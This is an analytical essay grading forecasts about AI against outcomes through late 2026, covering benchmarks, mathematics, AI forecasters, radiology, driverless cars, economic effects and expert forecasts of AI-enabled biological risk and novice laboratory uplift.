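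*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the AI Forecast Ledger's public record of prominent claims, makes company leaders look less accurate than Todd's review does. By September it had settled five claims and marked four as missed. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The ledger deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, so its low success rate doesn't represent everything that company leaders forecast. It also marks a claim as missed if the deadline passes, whereas Todd considers how late the event was, so a leader whose forecasts all came true a year late would do terribly in the ledger but fairly well in Todd's review.

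Todd's review dates from October 2026, which biases it toward finding that forecasts for the end of the year were too low. A forecast was clearly too low if the score or revenue had already passed it, but none could be shown to be too high until the end of December. Todd acknowledges that his prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high. This bias can't explain the result on FrontierMath, where the score was almost three times his forecast with months left in the year, but it may make the overall record look more one-sided than it will once the year is over.

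### Mathematics

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a survey of AI researchers that the same lead researcher ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in the 2023 round expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In December 2024 the median forecast was about 2054. The expected date had moved slightly later after a year in which AI improved quickly, although some of the change may be noise.

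Oddly, the same researchers in 2023 gave 2047 as the median date for machines that do every task better than people, three years before they expected AI to solve a famous open problem. These dates don't quite contradict each other, since people had failed to solve those problems too, but they suggest that the researchers saw such problems as a separate and higher barrier.

AI passed that barrier in 2026. In September OpenAI announced that its system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd wrote in October that formal validation could take several years, and that AI had by then solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, about 28 years before the researchers' median forecast.

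The expert panel had seemed much less surprised, but its median forecast, a 60% chance of such a result by 2040, amounts to only about 6% a year if spread evenly over 15 years. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters still put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem that year at 5%. The former Google chief Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who had predicted it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but one correct bold prediction is weak evidence of skill, because so many people make bold predictions.

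AI solved a Millennium problem within about 16 months of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Panel members who gave this low odds had sensible reasons. Gifted school students can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known methods, whereas a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it.

Mathematics may suit AI unusually well because a computer can check many answers and some whole proofs, so a system can practise without waiting for laboratory results or customer feedback. If that is why progress was so fast, forecasters may also underestimate progress in other fields with quick and reliable checks, such as programming. Their error in mathematics would be weaker evidence about fields where each test takes months.

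### Is AI an exception to normal forecasting skill?

Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls AI "a forecasting anomaly". Superforecasters' methods work well on elections, wars and economic statistics, but their forecasts of AI progress have been too low every year. If AI really is an exception, a good general forecasting record is little reason to trust someone's view of AI.

Some forecasting experts reply that there may be nothing to explain, because good forecasters using sound methods will sometimes miss. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. They were not independent, because the same advances raised all the scores. If a single cause had decided all four results, the chance would be that of the least likely one, 2.3% or about 1 in 43, and a well-calibrated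 forecaster will occasionally be that unlucky.

Repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck. Forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2021 and 2022, and again in 2025 and 2026, when they knew about the earlier misses and could have adjusted.

Forecasts of AI progress may have been too low partly because forecasters expect the status quo to continue. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs its own AI forecasters and instructs them to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is usually good advice, since about 70% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus end in "no", but it produces forecasts that are too low on a benchmark whose best score doubles in a year. Nobody seems to have tested how much of the error comes from this habit, but it would explain why human and AI forecasters have missed in the same direction.

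The AI Digest respondents predicted the 2025 FrontierMath result almost exactly but overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. An older Metaculus analysis of all the site's AI questions found that the community's forecasts clearly beat naive baselines.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has tended to err the other way, by predicting events too early. It has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Many of the wrong ones came true later. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Asian chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this took until about 2022. Its predictions were most accurate on products and company behaviour, and least accurate on investment and geopolitics, though it made only four on each of those two.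 Because the report favours striking predictions over safe ones, its misses would tend to be early.

People can forecast AI, at least over one year, but a good general forecasting record is a poor guide to whose AI forecasts to trust. People who follow the field closely and start from the recent trend have predicted the next year's benchmark scores better than generalists have, while generalists' more cautious forecasts have been more accurate on employment and economic growth. Nobody has yet given good reason to trust their forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, or how dangerous it will be, over anyone else's. Accuracy was unrelated to people's views of long-run risk in the 2022 tournament and to their timelines in the AI Digest survey.

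### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become good forecasters sooner than most people expected. The Forecasting Research Institute recalled in October 2025 that, earlier that year, the statistician Nate Silver had predicted AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one or two. In a panel survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many superforecasters thought an early AI win would mean little because many of the benchmark's questions are about weather, sport and financial data.

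By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a p-value of 0.41 for the best of them, built by the company Cassi AI. This means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The systems had matched the superforecasters but not beaten them, so the panel's dates have not strictly failed.

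Metaculus compares AI with people more directly, because its professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same new questions. For each question, it divides the AI team's probability for the actual outcome by the human team's, takes the natural logarithm and multiplies by 100. The score is the average over all questions. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team scored −20, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In early 2026, on 99 questions, it scored −1.25, a shortfall of about 1% that is too small to distinguish from chance. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

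In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), after AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in an unfinished Metaculus competition that summer. He now works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the outcome. He thinks the systems' main advantage is speed, because in half an hour they can do research that would take him a week. One of them read official results in Amharic for a question about an Ethiopian election. They still make mistakes with probability, are sometimes too sure of their reasoning, and miss connections that people would notice, though people also make these kinds of errors.

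Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters on ForecastBench worked largely alone in 2024 and had little chance to revise their answers, although teams that discuss and update their forecasts do better. It also suspects the AI systems of copying prediction market prices, which reflect how likely bettors think an outcome is. ForecastBench supplies the current market price with some questions, and one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

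*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested the objection on 527 ForecastBench entrants. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the market price they had been given, and none clearly did better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median both came close, so the objection applies to people too. Parity on these questions may partly mean that the best AI system and the best people both stay close to the market.

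Some researchers have claimed that AI beats superforecasters, based on tests that used questions whose outcomes were already known. *AI Forecasting in 2026* warns against relying on such tests, since information about the outcome can leak into a model's training data or search results. Leaks also make long-range skill hard to measure. A tester can't ask today's system to forecast 2020 from what people knew in 2010, because its training data includes what happened. Nobody has yet had time to score AI systems on forecasts made ten years ahead.

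Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. By November 2026, experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind superforecasters.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what causes what. Suppose a forecaster correctly says that the economy is more likely to be weak if the opposition wins the next election. If that is because a weak economy helps the opposition win, the forecast does not show that electing the opposition would harm the economy. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to measure whether AI systems can distinguish correlation from causation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change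 one decision and play on many times to see its effect, which they cannot do with an election.

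## What a technology can do, who uses it and what changes

Most of the AI forecasts that people have scored concern what the systems can do. Forecasts of who will use them, or of what will change as a result, need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- **Capability.** A system that can do the task exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Use.** Companies have built the ability into popular products or everyday work.
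- **Effect.** The technology has begun to change productivity, jobs, security or relations between countries by a measurable amount.

Someone who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right. Listeners easily miss this because a claim about what a technology can do suggests that people will use it and that its use will change things. Told that AI will read X-rays better than doctors, they may assume that hospitals will let it do so and will then need fewer doctors. But AI can be better at reading X-rays for decades without reducing the number of doctors hospitals need.

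The stage that matters depends on the decision. A government worried about cyberattacks has to watch capability, because a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it. A ministry that retrains workers can wait until it sees effects on jobs.

### What lies between the stages

A system that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Somebody then has to check its work, which can use up most of the time and money the system saves. Tests of capability rarely account for this checking, or for the effort of connecting a new system to old software.

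Regulators and insurers can limit the use of a system that works. In the United States, a company that retrains a medical AI model needs new approval for it, so hospitals tend to use models older than the best available. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, quotes standard insurance wording that covers only diagnoses a licensed physician has reviewed. One company sells a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor. It gets around the insurance limit by promising to pay for damage caused by the program's errors if the clinic has followed the instructions.

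Many technologies also require other investments before they bring large gains. When factories first adopted electricity, owners often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and left everything else in place. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. Sarma and colleagues cite research that puts the delay between first adoption and gains across US manufacturing at two to four decades. The delay may be shorter for AI, since people can start using software without rebuilding anything. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

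Habits can also prevent a useful tool from helping. In a 2004 trial, breast specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group who read the same images without prompts found 68%. Many of those with prompts seemed to take the absence of one as a sign that the image was clear.

Users may not notice when a tool fails to help. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and were much weaker than today's, so the trial is poor evidence about current tools. It is more useful as evidence that surveys of satisfied users can't establish whether a tool helps.

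### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

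The ten years have now passed, and American hospitals are short of radiologists. The country had 34,328 radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, according to a Yale study reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, an increase that barely kept pace with population growth. Hospitals offered 1,449 training places in 2025, a third more than in 2010. Average pay reached $571,000 that year, and about a fifth of the 7,469 jobs advertised in May 2026 had been open for more than 60 days.

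Hinton was partly right about capability. In 2017 a free program detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and by 2025 the US regulator had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. But most of these models did one task on one type of scan, and their accuracy could fall by up to 20 percentage points at a new hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that misclassified surgical staples as bleeding. The systems have since become broader, and *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes some that draft a preliminary interpretation of a scan.

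Use has grown more slowly. By a 2024 estimate, 48% of radiologists used AI at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of those who had begun trying or using it reported a high degree of success. *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) quotes the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz as saying that programs that detect abnormalities can even slow the work down, because doctors have to find out which detections are false. For example, if 5 of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, and a program finds all five but also flags 5% of the healthy women, doctors have to investigate about ten false alarms for each cancer.

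An older technology, software for reading mammograms, became widely used without having the expected effect. The US regulator approved it in 1998, after trials in which doctors did better with it. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 doctors used it for about 74% of mammograms. But in a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payments in 2018.

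Even excellent software might not have reduced the number of radiologists. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI took over all of that work, each radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as many cases, so a 60% rise in scans would keep them all busy. Scans per insured American rose by about that much between 2000 and 2008, while hospitals were replacing film with faster digital systems. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. AI could replace much more of their work.

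Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only of image analysis. This makes his forecast more accurate, but his advice to stop training radiologists still made sense only if hospitals were going to need fewer of them. If American hospitals had followed it, they would have lost about 1,200 new radiologists a year from around 2021 and would now have about 6,000 fewer, roughly 15% of the total.

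The job is not necessarily safe, either. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, but Congress could change that rule. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* projects 26% more radiologists in 2055 than in 2023 even if hospitals add no training places, but that figure doesn't measure demand for them. Critics of Hinton sometimes overstate their case too. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cites a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area alongside his remark, but technologists take the scans, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who read them.

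### Driverless cars

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he explains that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming the speeds are the same. He also keeps a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

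Brooks gave most of his own predictions as the earliest year in which something could happen:

| Prediction of January 2018 | Earliest year | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops and limited hours in a major US city | 2021 | Waymo offers more than this, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo offers something close to this, with remote human help |
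| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo operates in 13 or 14 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 | 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025 |

A prediction of this form fails only if the event comes early. Brooks calls his electric car prediction "way too optimistic", but it is still strictly correct, and would be even if sales never reached 30%. The executives named years by which things would happen, so their forecasts could fail only if those things happened later or not at all. Comparing the two success rates is therefore unfair to the executives, although missing all 18 is still a terrible result.

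Brooks's forecast for a taxi that stops anywhere is the hardest to judge. He accepts that by the start of 2025, years before 2032, Alphabet's Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He does not count it as driverless because the cars can call on people in a control centre, which he wrote they were believed to do every few miles. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data for the third quarter of 2026 that show 161,824 stops for remote help in 33.3 million miles, or one in about 200 miles. The state may count only some of the requests, but the gap between the two rates is large.

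Waymo's cars still sometimes need help from remote staff. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent staff so many requests to confirm what to do that a backlog built up and stationary cars blocked junctions. If driverless means that no human ever helps, Brooks's date has not been proved wrong. But he was much too pessimistic about when passengers could order a car with nobody at the wheel, which is what most people wanted to know.

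Waymo has spread faster than Brooks expected in January, when he thought it would probably reach ten cities during 2026. By September it was in 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, counts 13 metropolitan areas and cites Bloomberg estimates totaling at least 3,600 cars. In October Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, and Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported further growth in five areas. Driverless taxis would have to be in 50 cities by the end of 2027 to prove Brooks wrong, more than three times as many as Waymo had reached by September.

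Driverless taxis work and many people use them, but they have not yet changed how Californians travel overall. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But it drove nearly half of its miles in the third quarter without a passenger, and had only recently returned to freeways after a break of more than two months. Californians drive roughly 80 billion miles a quarter, so Waymo's share was about 0.04%.

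### Amara's saying

People often explain such cases with a saying credited to Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. According to the saying, we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

Forecasters could be too optimistic about a technology's adoption at first and too pessimistic later without changing their minds. Suppose 1% of firms use a new technology and the share doubles every year, while forecasters expect it to rise by five percentage points a year. They would expect 16% after three years, when the true figure is 8%, and 31% after six years, when the true figure is 64%.

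The saying is hard to refute, though, because Amara did not specify how long the short run lasts or whose estimates he meant. If a technology disappoints for thirty years, a believer can reply that the long run has not begun. People also tend to apply the saying to technologies that succeeded. In the 1950s and 1960s many people expected nuclear power to become extremely cheap and supersonic airliners to become common, and those long-run estimates were far too high.

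A proper test of the saying would start with a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed. The same people would forecast, at the same time, each technology's effect after, say, five years and thirty years. If the five-year forecasts were mostly too high and the thirty-year forecasts mostly too low, that would confirm the saying. Nobody seems to have run such a test. Mullins's study of old long-range forecasts measured when things happened but did not measure how much they mattered.

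Recent AI forecasts don't fit the first half of the saying well. Forecasters underestimated capability and revenue even one year ahead, and most correctly expected little effect on employment so far. The saying describes enthusiasts better than it describes forecasters in general. It is a reason to ask which stage a forecast is about, but not a way to predict whether a particular technology will matter in 2050.

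### AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world roughly as electricity and the internet did. They call AI "normal" but still expect it to have large effects over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models speed up only the early part of a long process. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn when to trust them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. In medicine and other dangerous work, society deliberately slows this process. Developers also have to learn much of what they need from real use, as Waymo did by driving millions of miles, and they cannot safely rush that learning. Counts of users can hide how little people use the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used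 generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

This view is about AI's effects, and it can be true even if AI's capabilities keep improving. Someone who holds it could accept that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and still expect hospitals to change slowly. Forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores were wrong about capabilities, so their errors are not evidence against this view.

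Faster adoption would be such evidence, and critics can point to AI revenue, which has grown much faster than forecast. Customers would hardly pay so much for something they did not use. But revenue measures use rather than benefit. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $100 billion a year, which is only about 0.3% of US output. Even if customers gained three times what they paid, the benefit would be about 1% of output.

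A stronger reply is that AI may remove the obstacles itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, a capable AI system might adapt itself to a company's software, train the staff and write the application to the regulator. Sarma and colleagues report this argument and note that it is hard to test with present data, because it concerns systems more capable than today's. The AI Futures Project thinks AI is already speeding up AI research 1.7-fold. This is an early hint that the argument may be right, though AI research has few licensing rules or insurers to slow it down. Similar gains in medicine or construction within a few years would be strong evidence against the normal technology view.

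### The economy in late 2026

About a quarter of US businesses and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years.

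Some economists expect the productivity gains from a new technology to be delayed, a pattern they call a productivity J-curve. Firms first spend heavily on training and reorganisation, which appear in the statistics as costs with little output, and the gains come later. The idea fits the history of electricity. But unless its supporters say by when they expect productivity to rise, it also fits a technology that will never raise productivity much.

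AI's effect on jobs is small or hard to see. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. By comparison, American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

Layoff counts miss people whom companies never hired. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The report's researchers point to AI as a possible cause. High interest rates and too much hiring during the pandemic could also explain some of the gap, and its size depends on which years are used to calculate the trend.

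### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical predictions have held up well. He expected training runs costing $100 million, popular chatbots, better results from models that write out their reasoning, and American limits on exports of AI chips. He was sometimes too cautious. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but a system from Meta was already beating most human players in an online league in 2022.

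Kokotajlo's political forecasts were less accurate. He expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into ideological territories, including one for the Western left and one for the Western right. China's internet was already separate, and some Americans have moved to sites aligned with their politics, but Democrats and Republicans still largely use the same few chatbots and search engines.

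He could make the technical forecasts by extending measured trends in computing power and model size, but he had no such trend for how voters, governments and companies would react to persuasive machines. One essay is a small sample, though, and readers remember this one because its technical forecasts did well.

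## Forecasts of AI in biology and medicine

Forecasters have recently made opposite mistakes about AI in biology. They expected AI systems to match experts on a written test years later than the systems did, and they overestimated how much similar systems would help beginners in a laboratory. The evidence comes from two Forecasting Research Institute studies of how much AI might raise the risk that people cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose.

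### A test score that came years early

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity (the prevention of biological accidents and attacks) and 22 superforecasters. One question concerned the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to solve problems that arise in virology experiments. Most participants thought that no AI system would match the best of five teams of virologists until after 2030. The study reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

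The experts' own forecasts made this result look alarming. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the study, that answer prompted the researchers to compare current models with the virologists. In a related scenario, the experts expected safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders to cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

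### Beginners in a laboratory

The second study concerned a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them internet access and the best AI models of summer 2025, and the other 76 internet access without AI. For eight weeks the participants worked without human guidance on low-risk tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks.

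In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the wet lab results before they came out.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
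| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasts of how many beginners would succeed with AI were clearly too high. If the true rate had been 27%, about 21 people in the AI group should have succeeded, and a result as low as four would have been almost impossible.

It is less clear that the forecasters were wrong about how much AI helps. Their median forecasts imply that AI multiplies the success rate by 2.25. Only nine people succeeded in the whole trial, so its main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Active Site acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

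The individual tasks give a better idea of the effect. With AI, 69% of participants grew human cells to the required standard, compared with 55% without it. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The forecasters' 2.25 is near the top of that range.

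Virologists made the least accurate predictions of the success rates, although the groups were too small to rank with confidence. Their medians imply that AI would raise success by only a third, however, which is closer to the pooled estimate than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians. Virologists seem to have overestimated beginners' ability more than they overestimated AI's help. Perhaps people who do such work every day forget how hard it was to learn, but the survey did not test this.

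### What the two results say together

An AI system can give correct advice on fixing an experiment without being much help to a beginner. The virology test describes the problem clearly, whereas a beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, recognise a bad answer and then do the work by hand. Someone who concluded from the first study that forecasts of AI are too low, and so raised every forecast, would have done even worse on the second.

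The trial also casts doubt on the risk estimates in the first study. The experts had assumed that a top score on the virology test would mean a fivefold rise in the risk of an epidemic. If such a score is a weaker sign of practical help than they assumed, the rise should be smaller. Before seeing the trial's results, the second group of forecasters gave a median risk of 0.3% for 2028. This matched the first group's baseline, even though AI had by then reached the score. The two groups were mostly different people answering slightly different questions, and some in the second group may not have known about the score, so the comparison is only suggestive.

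After learning the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change of this size is sensible for one trial of beginners using models that are now well over a year old. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's organisers, warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do for people in the real world. Participants may need longer to learn to use it well, and 40% of those with AI never gave it a picture of their work. The trial also tested only beginners, so its results don't measure how much AI would help a trained team.

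Beginners can use AI well when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Scale Labs, which helped run the study, reports that novices with AI consistently did better than those with only the internet, and beat trained experts on several of the tests. Together with the laboratory trial, this seemed to suggest that what held beginners back in the lab was a lack of hands-on skill, which people can't easily learn from text.

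### Why the help fell short

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity group that had worked on the first study, offered a different explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI models, and found that the models had often given wrong advice, even on a step that required computer analysis but no manual skill.

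The original paper counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right. The notebooks showed that only 29 went on to try a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those completed the task. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore about 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied. The higher figure probably overstates how well the others would have done with good advice, since people who ended up with a workable plan may also have been more able. Still, poor advice explains part of the disappointing result.

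Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, which could affect the result of a repeat trial. After seeing the original trial's result, the median forecaster expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Those forecasts may be too close to the original result, as forecasts of benchmark scores often have been. A repeat could also show that better advice only gets people as far as the next step they can't do.

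Better ways of delivering the advice might also help. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes a system that watches scientists work and guides them. After junior scientists trained with it for a week, a professor involved in the project could not distinguish their results on one procedure from an expert's. This is weak evidence because it covers only one procedure, and junior scientists start with more experience than most people in the trial had.

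### A century of biology in a decade

The boldest forecasts about AI and biology concern cures. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a biologist by training, predicted that AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into 5 to 10 years. According to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, he thinks the results could include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

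Amodei's forecast is conditional, because its 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists, which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought this could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer. Nobody can score the forecast until people agree that powerful AI exists, and they may not agree, since AI can now help prove famous theorems but is still poor at some things an ordinary biologist does.

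His reasoning has five main steps:

1. Powerful AI will do nearly everything biologists do, including choosing experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out.
2. About one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology.
3. A shortage of talented researchers holds back these discoveries more than the time experiments take.
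4. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue many at once.
5. Powerful AI could therefore make them at least ten times as fast, and medicine would mostly follow.

To support his claim about talent, Amodei points out that a small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people each time. He adds that many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. These are reasonable clues, but they come from discoveries that worked. Biologists in the 1980s also recorded many other oddities that never led to a tool, and it took experiments to find out which ones mattered. The same scientists may succeed repeatedly partly because early success brings them money and equipment.

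Amodei accepts that experiments limit how fast biology can progress. Cells take days or weeks to grow and animal studies take months, so he doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. He expects researchers to make up for slow experiments by running many at once.

Running more projects at once produces more medicines but does not make each one arrive sooner. Suppose that, starting today, AI multiplies the number of good new drugs entering human trials by ten, and each drug takes seven years to complete them. Patients would receive new drugs at the old rate for seven years, then at ten times that rate for the next three. Over the decade they would get 7 + 30 = 37 years' worth of new medicines at the old rate. If trials took one year instead, they would get 1 + 90 = 91 years' worth. Amodei's forecast for medicine therefore depends heavily on how long trials take and on whether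 hospitals could run ten times as many.

### Can trials go faster?

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. This is partly right, since very effective drugs would need much smaller trials. Suppose half of patients recover without treatment. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that raises recovery to 55%, a trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group. If the drug raises recovery to 80%, the trial needs fewer than 40 in each group.

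But smaller trials are worse at finding rare harms. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, doctors have to treat about 3,000 people. For some outcomes, a stronger drug doesn't shorten the wait either. A pill meant to prevent dementia ten years from now might need a ten-year trial, unless doctors find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the disease. Amodei recognises this problem for drugs against ageing, and hopes that AI will produce simulations, or better experiments on cells and animals, that predict what happens in people. At present, few treatments tested in animals are eventually approved.

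He also cites the messenger RNA vaccines against Covid-19, which took nine months to be approved and in his view should have taken about two. The vaccines are a favourable example because public money and high infection rates sped them up, and researchers can't rely on either in cancer and Alzheimer's trials.

Regulation is easier to change than biology, but changing it may save less time than people expect. The US regulator aims to finish a standard review within ten months of accepting an application, so abolishing the review would save less than a year. Rules about how companies must run trials probably cause more delay, and they are harder to drop because they also protect patients. Amodei adds that once a drug exists, doctors generally use it. That is true of many medicines, though some early gene therapies reached very few patients because of their price.

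### Hassabis and the end of disease

Demis Hassabis, who leads both Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, said in 2025 that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. He also said that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI could "maybe" cut the time to months or weeks. Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025) quotes him as hoping to see this "in the next couple of years". Fortune (2026) reported that he believes moving drug discovery from laboratories to computer simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient".

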